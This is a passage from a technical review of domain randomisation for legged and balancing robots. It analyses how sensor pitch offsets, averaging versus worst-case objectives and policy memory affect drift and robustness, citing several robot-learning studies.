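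Policies for real robots rarely receive the true state. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) treats locomotion with unknown physical parameters as a partially observed problem, because the robot cannot sense those parameters directly, and gives the policy 77 numbers instead of the full state. A robot cannot directly sense a chip tilt either.

Shifted readings cause two problems for a network. One is that a reading that was common in training can require a different command once there is an offset, as in the pendulum, so the command the network learned is wrong.

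On a humanoid with many sensors, the combination of readings may also be new. With a pitch offset, the feet and leg joints imply one torso tilt and the IMU measures another. If training never included an offset, the two never disagreed by a steady 3°. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out that a policy trained in one simulator can learn only about the inputs that simulator produces. Training in a family of simulators covers the union of their inputs. Outside that union, the training data do not determine the network's output, so it depends on some further assumption.

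**The optimum may not be unique.** Quite different policies can earn similar rewards. *MPC-Injection* (2026) mixes experience from a model-based controller into a policy's training data, and varies the proportion without changing the reward. Policies trained with several of these proportions reached similar returns. With none of the controller's data, a simulated two-legged walker scooted along with its torso dragging on the ground, while with 25 per cent it walked upright.

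Sensor use has the same freedom. When a humanoid stands with its feet flat on a level floor, its leg-joint angles add up to the tilt of its torso. So the policy has two measures of the same quantity, φ_IMU and φ_legs, and can balance on any mixture

φ = w φ_IMU + (1 − w) φ_legs.

In a simulator without noise or offsets, the two measures are equal, so every w gives identical commands and identical reward. On a robot whose chip is tilted by m and whose joint zeros add up to an error n, the mixture is wrong by wm + (1 − w)n. The error comes only from the joint zeros when w = 0 and only from the chip when w = 1. Since the training reward doesn't distinguish between these policies, the network's starting weights or some detail of the learning algorithm may determine which one training produces.

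Training may not find a good policy even when one exists. Liu and colleagues trained the same controller design in two ways. It completed 73.6 per cent of its simulated motions when it learned from scratch by reinforcement learning alone, and 98.9 per cent when it also learned to imitate a teacher policy that had extra information. The finished controller had the same inputs in both cases, so the first training run had settled on a worse policy than those inputs allowed. Whether this happens with offsets depends on how much they affect the reward. For the balancing robot, there is little reason to be confident that training will find the better policy, because slow drift reduces the reward so little.

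Tilting the IMU on a real robot does not change the physics. But an engineer who sees a pitch offset on hardware seldom knows that the IMU is the cause. If the cause is a misplaced battery, the physics has changed, and the first line of the argument is false for that robot. Real offsets may also change while the robot runs, as Backhouse and colleagues suspected of theirs, whereas the tilt in the argument is constant.

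### Relations that never changed in training

Machine-learning researchers also use "invariant" for a relation between a model's inputs and the right answer that holds across several training environments. Arjovsky proposes searching for such relations across simulators. A correlation that depends on particular simulated parameters is unlikely to hold in the real world, while one that holds in every simulator is more likely to.

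Domain randomisation works only if the training environments differ in the relevant respect. A relation that stayed constant because nobody varied it looks the same in the training data as a law of physics, and a policy may come to rely on either.

If every episode has zero offset, "the pitch reading equals the lean" is an invariant of the simulator. A constant nonzero offset also creates an invariant. *Learning to Crawl* (2025), a simulation study of a soft crawling robot, gives the simulated IMU a bias of 0.05 along with random noise. For a policy trained only at that bias, a perfect sensor would be a departure from the training conditions.

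Do and colleagues produced this effect deliberately, using a shift in time instead of angle. Their system includes an encoder, a network that turns a reference motion into a compact code for the policy to follow. They retrained it with each piece of motion paired with the code for a moment two video frames (67 milliseconds) away. The encoder learned the shifted pairing because nothing in the training data distinguished a consistent error from a correct relation. When it was then given correct input, its codes were off by exactly two frames. The error also matched the shift when they repeated this with two frames in the opposite direction and with four frames.

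Level ground is a less obvious case that bears directly on pitch. Do and colleagues train their humanoids on flat terrain, where the legs provide the second measure of tilt described above. That measure is wrong by 3° on a 3° slope.

The noise settings may even encourage a policy to rely on the leg measure. The recipe adds noise of ±0.1 to the IMU's pitch reading and ±0.01 to each joint angle, plus a fixed joint-zero error of up to ±0.01. If all of these are in radians and the leg measure uses a hip, a knee and an ankle, the least noisy mixture for a robot standing still gives the IMU a weight of only about 6 per cent. Averaging over the 11 past steps that these policies receive raises that weight to about a quarter, because the joint-zero errors don't average out. A policy that used this mixture would have an error of more than 2° in its tilt estimate on the 3° slope. Do and colleagues did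 not measure how their policies combine the sensors, so this is only an inference from the noise settings.

Liu and colleagues train on ground whose height varies by 1 to 5 mm. A 5 mm bump under one end of a 20 cm foot tilts it by 1.4°, so the relation between the legs and gravity varies at least a little in their simulator.

When the simulator draws the pitch offset once per episode, the offset stays constant within each episode, so the policy never trains on one that changes partway through. A policy with memory could learn to estimate the offset in the first second and never revise the estimate. That would score well in every training episode, but the estimate would be wrong once the robot picked up a box and the offset changed.

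### How to test for each property

| Property | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator invariance | Replay one fixed sequence of commands from the same starting state at several values of λ | identical motion and reward |
| Action invariance | Record physical states, recompute the readings for each λ, and feed them to the policy | identical commands |
| Performance invariance | Run the robot at many values of λ with all else fixed | a flat curve, within run-to-run variation |
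| Robustness | The same runs | a curve that stays above the stated level across the range |

D'urso and colleagues use a version of the action test. They show the policy an original and an altered image of the same scene and measure how much its command changes, with each component scaled by its usual variation. They report that larger changes are associated with more failures. They also point out that the change does not measure error, because both commands could be wrong.

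For a balancing policy, the change in command also doesn't fully determine the harm. In the pendulum, the change equals k₁b, but the drift also depends on k₃, so two policies with the same change in command can drift at different speeds. The action test can detect dependence on the offset without new runs of the robot, and the sweep then measures how much harm that dependence does.

A useful sweep for pitch offset would cover both signs and go well beyond the randomisation range. It should use the same starting states and pushes at every offset, and test several separately trained policies, because they can use the sensors differently. Each test run must be long enough for the robot to settle, because the robot in the worked example first moves in the opposite direction to its final drift. Chip tilt, centre of mass and joint zeros each need a separate sweep. To expose reliance on a relation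 that was constant in training, the tester has to break that relation, for example by tilting the floor or changing the offset mid-run.

The closest published result to such a curve is from Do and colleagues, though it is for a different quantity. They added a fixed error to the joint angles in the reference motion given to their encoder and increased it in steps, leaving the robot's own sensors correct. The table gives the error in degrees, converted from their base value of 0.027 radians (root mean square over the joints).

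| Constant error in the encoder's input | Agreement of the code with its target | Joint tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.892 | 0.166 rad |
| 1.5° | 0.890 | 0.163 rad |
| 3.1° | 0.883 | 0.161 rad |
| 6.2° | 0.858 | 0.165 rad |
| 12.4° | 0.765 | 0.191 rad |
| 24.8° | 0.521 | 0.285 rad |

With an error of up to 6°, the encoder's output shifts and the robot tracks as well as before. Beyond that, tracking gets worse quickly. Testing only at 6° would have made the error seem harmless, and testing only at 25° would have made the system seem fragile. The curve doesn't show how well these robots would balance with a tilted IMU, but an equivalent curve for pitch offset would show how much offset they tolerate.

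Both Liu and colleagues and Do and colleagues switch randomisation off for evaluation, which reduces the curve to one point. Liu and colleagues run 2,048 simulated attempts per controller, and the spread they report is variation between those attempts. More attempts of the same kind would not reveal any dependence on an offset. Switching randomisation off is reasonable for comparing motion trackers, the aim of both papers, but it means that two policies with equal scores could respond very differently to an offset. Zhao and colleagues found a related problem in 2019, when choosing learning algorithms by their score under training conditions led to the wrong choice for different test conditions.

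Leaving randomisation on and reporting the average only partly fixes the problem. A policy that succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts with offsets drawn uniformly from ±4° may fail occasionally at every offset, or it may always fail beyond 3.6° in either direction and never below that. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) recommends testing at the nominal setting and at parameter values and sensor conditions held out of training, and warns that randomising implausible or inconsistent combinations can "teach the wrong invariances".

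The choice of J can also hide an offset. Do and colleagues score the robot's joint angles and its body positions relative to its pelvis. A robot that leans as a rigid whole, or slides steadily across the room, can score perfectly on both. Liu and colleagues also measure hand and head positions against a frame that stays fixed for one second at a time. A drift of 0.17 m/s would produce an error in that measure that grows to 17 cm before each reset, which is large compared with their best controllers' average error of 5 to 6 cm.

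Hardware results don't isolate the effect of an offset either. The joint tracking error reported by Do and colleagues was 0.202 radians in simulation and 0.221 on the real robot, but the difference combines the effects of motors, delays, friction and any offsets.

For IMU tilt, however, engineers can run the sweep on the real robot without changing its hardware. Software can rotate the gravity and turn-rate readings by a chosen angle before they reach the policy, leaving the physics unaffected, as in the simulator. The robot's own unknown offset adds to every chosen angle, so the curve shifts sideways but keeps its shape.

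## What training on an average over parameters rewards

A sweep over pitch offset produces a curve of performance against offset. Domain randomisation trains on the same curve but uses only its average height. With an offset b uniform between −B and +B and an expected return J(π, b), the averaging objective given earlier becomes

J̄(π) = (1/2B) ∫ J(π, b) db, integrated from −B to B.

A policy can score well under this formula even if it does badly near the ends of the range, as long as it gains enough in the middle. So the curve doesn't have to be flat, and the robot doesn't have to stay upright at every offset.

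### Trading the edges for the middle

Suppose a fast policy earns a full reward of 1 at offsets up to 3.8° in either direction, but falls at once and earns nothing at larger offsets. A slower policy earns 0.92 at every offset. With a randomisation range of ±4°, the fast policy falls in 5 per cent of episodes and averages 0.95, so it scores better than the slower policy even though it always fails between 3.8° and 4°. With a range of ±4.5°, it falls in about 16 per cent of episodes and averages 0.84, so the slower policy scores better.

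The changeover comes at a range of ±4.13°. Widening the range by a fraction of a degree can therefore change how the robot moves at every offset, including zero. This is one reason wide ranges produce cautious policies. A fall forfeits all the reward left in the episode, so once falls at the edges of the range are common enough, slowing down at every offset gives a higher average reward.

The reward for speed also affects how often the highest-scoring policy falls. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with domain randomisation on a scanned 419-metre section of mountain-bike trail. When the reward for forward speed levelled off at 2 m/s, the simulated robot took 75.2 seconds and completed every run. When it levelled off at 10 m/s, the robot took 42.7 seconds and failed 11 per cent of the time. They switched randomisation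 off for these tests, so the failures came from varied starting conditions rather than varied parameters, but in both cases a policy can earn more reward on average by going faster and failing more often.

### A reward that flattens near zero

The velocity reward exp(−v²/0.25), with v in m/s, has the same form as Hou and colleagues' velocity term but is about half as sharp. If the balancing robot has no position feedback and uses the worked gains, a 1° offset makes it drift at 0.17 m/s, which lowers this reward by about 11 per cent. A drift of 0.05 m/s lowers it by only 1 per cent.

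Training responds to the slope of the reward, which is 8v exp(−4v²). At a drift of 0.17 m/s, reducing the drift by 1 cm/s raises the reward by about 1.2 per cent of its maximum. The gain is 0.4 per cent at 0.05 m/s and less than 0.1 per cent at 0.01 m/s. So the gain from further reducing the policy's dependence on the offset becomes very small before the dependence is gone.

The incentive to reduce drift also weakens at high drift speeds. The slope is steepest at 0.35 m/s, and by 1 m/s a reduction of 1 cm/s gains only 0.15 per cent. If a policy drifts that fast at the edge of a wide range, training gains less by reducing the drift there than by reducing a drift of 0.05 m/s in the middle by the same amount.

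A sharper exponential doesn't solve both problems. With Hou and colleagues' version, a drift of 0.05 m/s lowers the reward by 2 per cent instead of 1, but the slope starts to fall once the drift exceeds about 0.25 m/s. A penalty on the absolute speed, like Backhouse and colleagues', keeps its slope all the way down to zero, but they gave it so little weight that the exponential is steeper until the drift falls to about 0.01 m/s.

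Another option is to include position in the reward, as *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* does with the term exp(−‖p − p̂‖²), where p is the body's position in metres and p̂ is a reference that moves at the commanded speed. A drift of 0.05 m/s puts the robot half a metre off after ten seconds, which lowers this term by 22 per cent. The average reduction over those ten seconds is nearly 8 per cent. This makes slow drift worth correcting, but the policy still needs readings that reveal it. Xie and colleagues' policy doesn't receive the horizontal position, because estimates of it tend to drift on a real robot.

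### How a wider range changes the pendulum's controller

In the pendulum model, raising the speed gain k₃ reduces the drift but eventually makes the robot slow to recover from a push. The table gives the average cost of the settled drift for two randomisation ranges, with k₁ = 30 and k₂ = 8 held fixed.

| k₃ | Drift per degree | Average reward lost, ±1° | Average reward lost, ±4° | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% |
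|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 m/s | 3.9% | 40% | 0.55 s |
| 6 | 0.087 m/s | 1.0% | 14% | 0.58 s |
| 9 | 0.058 m/s | 0.4% | 7% | 1.3 s |

Going from 3 to 6 has almost no drawback. Going from 6 to 9 more than doubles the recovery time, and the robot rocks back and forth about once a second while it recovers. With offsets of ±1°, going from 6 to 9 gains only 0.6 per cent of the reward, so if the simulator also pushes the robot occasionally, training will probably stop near 6. With offsets of ±4°, it gains 7 per cent, which may well outweigh the rocking.

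A memoryless policy can't apply the higher gain only when the offset is large, because a single observation doesn't determine the offset. A controller trained on the wider range can therefore be worse at handling pushes, even on a robot with no offset.

### Average against worst case

The obvious alternative is to maximise the return at the worst parameter value:

max over π of min over b of J(π, b).

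This objective would pick the slow policy in the earlier example for any range that extends beyond 3.8°, however rarely the fast one fell.

The two objectives can also differ in the offsets at which a policy should drift. Suppose half the training episodes have no offset and the other half have an offset of 5.7°. With the worked gains, the drifts at the two offsets differ by 1 m/s, and adding a constant to the pitch reading only changes how the policy divides this difference between them. An even split gives drifts of 0.5 m/s in opposite directions and a reward of 0.37 at both offsets. Standing still at one offset and drifting at 1 m/s at the other gives rewards of 1 and 0.02, which average 0.51. The even split is therefore best under the worst-case objective, while the average is higher for a policy that earns almost no reward in half of its episodes. If the offsets differed by only 1°,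 the even split would be best under both objectives.

In control theory, designing for the worst case is called robust control. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) describes a trade-off between robust control and domain randomisation. Robust control comes with guarantees that domain randomisation largely lacks, but designing for the worst case often makes controllers too conservative. Domain randomisation is easy to implement and makes good use of graphics cards.

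A worst-case objective also depends heavily on the ends of the range, which engineers often choose by guesswork. If the task is impossible at one end, every policy has the same worst case, so the objective can't be used to rank them. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, ran into a milder form of this problem with a method that trains more often on difficult settings. They first varied a simulated lunar lander's engine strength from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the lander almost always hit the ground too fast. The method concentrated on those nearly impossible settings and produced degenerate policies until the researchers raised the lower limit.

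### What theory guarantees for linear systems

For linear systems with a quadratic cost, there are now proofs that training on the average can find the best controller. Nguyen-Le and Matni consider systems of the form

x_next = Ax + Bu + w, with u = −Kx,

where x is the state, u the command, w random noise and K the table of gains to be learned. The cost J(K; A, B) is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on states and commands. The software draws the matrices A and B at random, and the goal is the lowest average cost.

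That average isn't a convex function of K, so gradient descent could get stuck. They prove that it doesn't if the systems are similar enough and the starting controller stabilises all of them and is already fairly good. With exact gradients, the gap to the best possible average cost then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. If the gradients are instead estimated from a fresh random batch of systems at each step, the method gets within any chosen distance of the optimum with high probability, as long as the batches are large enough.

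The similarity condition requires the spread of the matrices to be smaller than 1/(50,000 J⁶), where J is the best achievable cost for a single system. Under Nguyen-Le and Matni's assumptions about noise and cost weights, J is at least as large as the number of state variables. A pole balanced on a cart has four state variables, so its matrices could differ by at most about five parts in a billion. Nguyen-Le and Matni call their conditions "very restrictive" and list loosening them as future work.

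With so little variation, the edges of the range hardly matter. A lemma in the proof shows that a reasonably good controller's cost on any single system is at most twice its average cost. The theorem therefore guarantees the optimum only when the worst-case cost can't be far above the average, and doesn't cover the wide ranges where the two differ.

Quadratic cost also penalises falling more heavily than a typical robot reward does. An unstable system has infinite cost in the long run, so a controller that fails on even 1 per cent of the systems has an infinite average cost. In reinforcement learning, a fall loses at most the reward left in the episode, so the fast policy could score well while falling at the edges.

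The theorem doesn't cover a pitch offset. It assumes that only A and B vary and that the controller receives the true state. Treating the offset as an extra state variable wouldn't help, because the controller would then receive its value directly.

Their numerical test goes well beyond what the theorem covers. They balance a pole on a cart, with the pole's length drawn between 0.2 and 0.8 m, and tune the batch size and step size by trial. In 1,000 trials, drawing eight new poles at each step gave lower average costs and more consistent controllers than reusing the same eight throughout, but took 22 per cent more computing time. This result is relevant to recipes that draw parameters only once per simulated robot, such as the one used by Do and colleagues. But that recipe uses 4,096 robots instead of eight, so a fixed sample probably does much less harm there. The test did not include a worst-case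 design.

### Uneven, slower and widely spread policies

The experiments with trained networks vary masses, engine strength or friction, not pitch offset, so they can test what averaging does in general but not how a policy handles a tilted IMU.

Mehta and colleagues found that uniform sampling can leave part of the range unsolved. They trained policies for the lunar lander with engine strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 20. They then tested each strength in 25 trials, with five starts for each of five training runs. The policies landed well with strong engines but failed with weak ones. Training only on strengths from 8 to 11, a quarter of the range, gave better results across the whole range.

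All the policies solved the task at engine strengths above 12, so the one trained on weak engines probably also had a higher average over the full range than the one trained uniformly. If so, uniform training missed a policy that was better by its own objective, and the result doesn't show a policy giving up performance at the edge of the range to gain in the middle. Unevenness can come from the optimiser as well as from an averaging objective that permits it.

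Their remedy, active domain randomisation, learns which settings to sample. A second network classifies runs as coming from the standard simulator or a varied one, and the sampler earns reward for settings that make the runs easy to classify. On the lander, the sampler chose settings almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy could handle them, and finally moved to weak ones. The resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the hand-picked range. On two real robot arms, with 125 runs per method in each setting, policies trained this way did at least as well as uniformly trained ones, and their results varied less.

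Jia, Roche and How (2026), in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, show how much caution can depend on the controller. They compared two designs on a four-legged robot. The harmonic controller builds each joint's movement from a few sine and cosine waves, which feedback can adjust within limits. The direct controller uses a network to output joint targets. Training varied the trunk's mass and inertia, friction, joint stiffness and damping, and added noise and pushes. The table gives the median speed in m/s of the runs that stayed upright, with the number of falls out of eight starts in brackets.

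| Controller | Command 2 m/s | Command 3 m/s | Command 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 2.08 (1) | 3.09 (2) | 3.87 (2) |
| Harmonic, randomised | 2.15 (0) | 2.83 (0) | 2.86 (0) |
| Harmonic, randomised, with joint feedback | 2.07 (0) | 2.88 (0) | 3.28 (0) |
| Direct | 2.00 (0) | 2.99 (1) | 3.86 (1) |
| Direct, randomised | 2.00 (0) | 2.97 (0) | 3.78 (0) |

At the highest commanded speed, randomisation eliminated falls for both controllers, but it slowed the harmonic controller by 26 per cent and the direct controller by 2 per cent. If a fall counts as zero speed, the harmonic controller averages roughly 2.9 m/s with or without randomisation, because eliminating falls roughly offsets the slower gait. The direct controller's average rises from 3.4 to 3.8 m/s with randomisation.

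Adding joint speeds and joint tracking errors to the harmonic controller's readings recovered about two fifths of the lost speed. This fits the idea that the policy moves cautiously partly because its readings don't identify which version of the robot it is controlling. But each row reports a single trained policy, tested only in the standard simulator, and another training run might give different speeds.

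Averaging also doesn't reward consistency. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two policies to balance an inverted pendulum on a flying quadrotor. One trained with fixed parameters. The other trained with mass, inertia and motor response times scaled by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, the fixed policy scored 440 ± 176 and the randomised one 643 ± 232.

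The mean rose by 46 per cent. The spread also grew, but by less, falling from 40 to 36 per cent of the mean. Haridevan and colleagues don't say how many training runs this comparison used. On a simpler hovering task in the same simulator, five runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 7 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. They also don't break the scores down by parameter value, so the spread could come from a few bad combinations or from differences between episodes across all combinations.

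A spread this large would make the last part of a drift hard to detect. If two policies differed by 1 per cent in mean score and each varied by 36 per cent between episodes, telling them apart reliably would take about 10,000 episodes of each. Training a balancing robot can involve far more episodes, but the small gain competes with every other improvement available at the time.

### Is randomisation necessary?

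*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* is the best-known case against routine use of dynamics randomisation. Xie and colleagues trained policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, without randomising its dynamics, and the policies walked on the real robot without further training. The trotting policy carried an extra 10 kg on hardware and tolerated a 16-millisecond delay, close to its limits in simulation. An earlier project needed extra adaptation on the same type of robot. The paper attributes the difference to design choices, mainly softer joint control and the use of an estimated body velocity. When Xie and colleagues reversed either choice, the policies failed on hardware with or without randomisation.

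Randomising mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay together also reduced the trot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s. Randomising only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, raised the delay the robot could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds, in simulation and on hardware. The paper concludes that engineers should randomise only parameters whose errors are large enough to matter.

Their slope tests are the closest to testing a pitch offset, although a slope also changes the physics. The trotting policies trained without slopes could climb 11° and descend 6° in simulation. The one they tested on hardware could climb 4° and descend 6°. They trained two designs with and without randomising the other parameters, and randomisation did not consistently help. With it, the steepest descent fell from 5° to 1° for the trot with stiff joints, but rose from 7° to 9° for a pacing gait without velocity readings.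 Randomising mass and delay therefore seems a poor substitute for varying tilt.

A policy passed the tests if the robot stayed balanced for more than ten seconds, whatever its speed, so a policy that let the robot drift steadily would have passed. The study therefore shows that a robot can walk without randomised dynamics, but not that it would stand still with a pitch offset.

Jenelten and colleagues report the opposite experience with their bicycle robot, which has to balance constantly and can't correct a bad take-off once it is in the air. On an indoor course with a ramp, a 1.2-metre gap and a staircase landing, their policy succeeded in 99 per cent of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. Earlier in development, the real robot had slipped off the ramp, overshot the stairs or struck their front edge, sometimes breaking wheels or the frame. They wanted a conservative policy, and they credit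 several months of careful domain randomisation and changes to the course with making it conservative enough to avoid these failures.

They did not report a comparison in which only randomisation changed, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from randomisation. Their account is still consistent with Xie and colleagues' advice, because a small error at take-off can destroy the bicycle robot, while Laikago had wide margins for the errors its simulator left out. By the same test, pitch offset is worth randomising on a balancing robot, where an error of one degree is common and has a visible effect.

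## Whether a policy with memory can work out the offset

A memoryless policy can't stand still at every offset, because the same pitch reading can come from a real lean or from an offset. A policy with memory can compare the reading with the motion that followed. If the wheels stay still for a tenth of a second, a robot leaning by 1° will be tipping at about 2° per second, while an upright robot with a 1° offset will not have moved.

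### A hidden parameter and a prior

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) treats domain randomisation as a problem of partial information, because the policy cannot observe which version of the task the simulator has drawn for the episode. It models the problem as a latent Markov decision process, where the aim is to find the best history-dependent policy across the set of versions, and its theory stresses the importance of memory. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2025), in *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression*, apply the same formulation to a simulated vehicle powertrain. Their policy is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next so that it can infer the randomised dynamics.

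In principle, the best policy with memory acts on a belief, a probability distribution over everything it can't measure, given all its past readings and commands. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) describes such a belief as the standard interpretation of a recurrent policy's memory. A policy that acts on the exact belief does as well as one that stores the whole history. For the pendulum, the belief covers the true lean and the offset.

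Before the first reading, the only information about the offset is the distribution from which training drew it, so the randomisation range acts as a prior. Suppose the first few readings locate the offset with a standard error of 1°. If training drew offsets uniformly from ±1°, the best linear estimate is a quarter of the value the readings give. With a range of ±4°, it is 84 per cent. A policy trained on a narrow range should therefore be slower to correct an offset, even one inside that range.

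An offset outside the training range is even harder to work out. If training never went beyond ±1°, exact Bayesian reasoning can't put the offset above 1°, however long the robot runs. If the real offset were 3°, at least 2° would remain uncorrected. With the gains from the worked example, a 2° error would cause a drift of 0.35 m/s. A trained network has no such hard limit, but its training doesn't determine how it responds to offsets outside the range.

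### Recovering the offset from the robot's motion

The pendulum equation can be rearranged as gθ = ℓθ'' + u. The right-hand side contains only the pitch acceleration and the wheel acceleration, so the robot can find its true lean without using the pitch reading at all. Accelerations calculated from noisy readings are poor, but averaging over a window of length T removes the need for them:

mean lean = (ℓ Δφ' + Δv)/(gT),

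where Δφ' and Δv are the changes in pitch rate and wheel speed from the start of the window to the end. The offset is then

b = mean reading − mean lean.

The robot that drifts steadily at 0.17 m/s hardly changes its pitch rate or wheel speed over any second, so its mean lean must be close to zero. If the pitch reading averages 1° over that second, all of it is offset. The robot doesn't need to make any special movement to measure the offset.

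Other errors also have fairly little effect on the calculation. A constant gyroscope bias cancels in Δφ'. The length ℓ matters little once the robot has settled, because the change in pitch rate that it multiplies is then close to zero. *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments* (2025) sets up a similar two-wheeled robot with wheel acceleration as the command and a noisy turn rate as the measurement. Tilting the chip in pitch doesn't change that measurement, so a controller that relies on it has no tilt reading to be offset.

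### Causes that stay confounded

The robot can recover only the difference b = m − c between the chip's tilt and the angle of the centre of mass in this way. It can't separate the two with more data from the same kind of motion.

To stand still, the controller needs only the robot's lean, which is the difference between its pitch and its balance angle. A mechanical change that shifts the balance angle can therefore be corrected in the pitch estimate. Detailleur and colleagues replaced their robot's standard batteries with a power bank, which moved the balance angle by about −0.078 radians (−4.5°). They measured this shift and subtracted it from the pitch estimate before the controller received it.

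The separate values matter if the robot must also keep its body upright, or if an engineer wants to know what to repair. Holding the body's design axis vertical in a jig gives m directly. On a robot with joints, changing posture also helps separate them, because it moves the centre of mass without changing the chip's tilt relative to the body. In *Online Center of Mass Estimation for a Humanoid Wheeled Inverted Pendulum Robot*, Zafar, Patel and colleagues (2018) use a learned set of poses to correct the mass model of a wheeled humanoid with 19 degrees of freedom. They express the model's inaccuracies as a centre-of-mass error, so their estimate could include the effect of a tilted chip unless someone measures the tilt separately.

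Ground slope can also look like an offset. On an upward slope, the wheels touch the ground slightly uphill of the axle, so the robot has to lean uphill to stand still. For a slope α, the lean is about (Mr/mh)α, where M here means only the robot's total mass, and r, m and h are as before. A 3° slope changes the standing pitch reading by about 0.3° if the wheels have a radius of 5 cm, the body's centre of mass is 50 cm above the axle and nearly all the mass is in the body.

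Motor torque distinguishes a slope from an offset. On level ground the robot needs no steady torque to stand, whatever its offset, but a 10 kg robot with those wheels needs about 0.26 N·m to hold its place on the 3° slope. Gear friction can mask a torque that small. Turning the robot around also distinguishes the two, because the slope's effect changes sign and the offset does not. A policy with neither motor torque as an input nor a memory of its heading has to treat a gentle slope as part of the offset.

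### How much memory is enough

Many policies receive their own last command along with the current readings. That is a form of memory, but in the pendulum model it isn't enough to work out the offset.

Standing still at every offset still requires the policy to ignore the pitch reading near rest, by the same argument as for a memoryless policy. What remains is the response to pitch rate, speed and the last command. In continuous time this becomes

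u' = −au + K₂θ' + K₃v,

where a, K₂ and K₃ are constants that training may choose. Substituting this into the equations of motion gives

ℓs⁴ + aℓs³ + (K₂ − ℓK₃ − g)s² − ags + gK₃ = 0.

The coefficients of s³ and s are aℓ and −ag. If a is not zero, they have opposite signs, so at least one disturbance grows. If a is zero, both coefficients are zero and the roots come in pairs s and −s, so the best possible outcome is a swing that never dies away. Therefore, no choice of the three constants makes the robot settle. A real controller works in steps, and at 50 steps a second this adds small terms that the result does not cover.

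On a robot whose policy commands wheel velocity, such as Upkie, the last command may add even less information. If the wheels follow the command immediately, it equals the current wheel speed, which the policy already receives.

A single stored number is enough if it is the right one. Let the controller keep a running average p of the pitch reading and respond to the difference:

u = k₁(φ − p) + k₂φ' + k₃v, with p' = (φ − p)/τ.

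Here τ sets how far back the average reaches. When the robot has settled, p equals φ, the pitch term vanishes and the speed must be zero, whatever the offset. The characteristic equation is

ℓs⁴ + (k₂ − ℓk₃ + ℓ/τ)s³ + (k₁ − g + (k₂ − ℓk₃)/τ)s² + g(k₃ − 1/τ)s + gk₃/τ = 0,

so stability requires τ to be greater than 1/k₃, and in practice somewhat more. With the worked gains the limit is about 0.57 seconds. The next table shows the effect of τ for a robot that starts upright and at rest with p = 0 and an offset of 1°.

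| τ | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% | Distance rolled before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | it grows | – |
| 1 s | 4.2 s | 0.17 m |
| 2 s | 1.7 s | 0.35 m |
| 4 s | 2.7 s | 0.70 m |

Before it stops, the robot rolls a distance equal to its old drift speed multiplied by τ, so a longer τ lets it roll further. If τ is too short, the average absorbs real leans along with the offset, and the robot rocks or falls. Even with the best setting, the controller takes three times as long to recover from a push as it did without the average, when it recovered in 0.55 seconds but never stopped drifting.

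Past commands can also be enough if the policy receives more than the latest one. The rule u = 6y + 8.5φ' + v, where y is a fading sum of recent commands given by y' = u − 5y, stabilises the model at every offset without using past readings. It is a poor controller, since a disturbance takes over eight seconds to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size.

Many networks instead store the last few readings in a fixed window, and the averaging formula gives a rough estimate of how accurately a window can determine the offset. If the measured change in wheel speed is wrong by 0.05 m/s, the error in the offset is 1.5° with a 0.2-second window and 0.16° with a 1.8-second window. The policies of Do and colleagues receive 11 past steps, or about 0.2 seconds. A window that short can help with delays and noisy turn rates but still provide little information about an offset of one degree. A policy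 whose window includes its own commands can estimate the offset more accurately, because those commands depend partly on older readings, but it has to learn to use them this way during training.

### Memory that training leaves unused

A policy with memory can store an estimate of the pitch offset, but training won't necessarily produce one. Some methods train a separate adaptation module to output the estimate. An ordinary recurrent policy has to learn it as a by-product of earning reward, and removing the last few centimetres per second of drift adds very little reward.

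A policy can infer its lean from measured wheel speed or from its own commands. The two cues work equally well in a simulator with ideal motors, but they may differ on a real robot, where gear friction may keep the wheels from responding to a small command. If the policy keeps commanding 0.1 m/s² and the wheels don't respond, an estimate based on commands will be wrong by about 0.6°, because it assumes the motors behave as they did in the simulator.

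Changes during a run are a separate difficulty. Babu (2026) tested this in a student course project, *Structured Action-Effect Observables for Residual RL under Hidden Actuator Drift*, using hidden actuator faults on simulated walking and hopping robots. A second, smaller policy added corrections to a fixed, already trained one, based on recent commands and the changes that followed them. One of the faults, called "mismatch" in the project, changes the actuators' gain or adds a constant bias, so it is fairly close to an offset.

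With a constant mismatch, the corrections raised a two-legged walker's score by 336 ± 215 points in one of the better configurations. When the mismatch grew smoothly during the run, the gain was 1,142 ± 25. The corrections lowered scores when faults switched abruptly, which training had not included. The drop was 82 ± 39 points when a hopping robot's delay switched, and 344 ± 264 in a test that combined several faults on a four-legged robot.

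Most of these figures come from three runs each, and the project reports several hundred combinations of robot, fault and method, so the largest gains are partly due to selection. The losses on abrupt switches are more persuasive because a simple mechanism would explain them. Just after a switch, most of the history still comes from the old fault, so a correction based on that history can be in the wrong direction.

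### An aircraft that kept its steady-state error

The clearest hardware failure occurred in flight tests in September 2021. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a network to hold a small flying-wing aircraft at a commanded roll and pitch. At the start of each simulated episode, they randomly chose new aircraft parameters and a new steady wind of up to 15 m/s.

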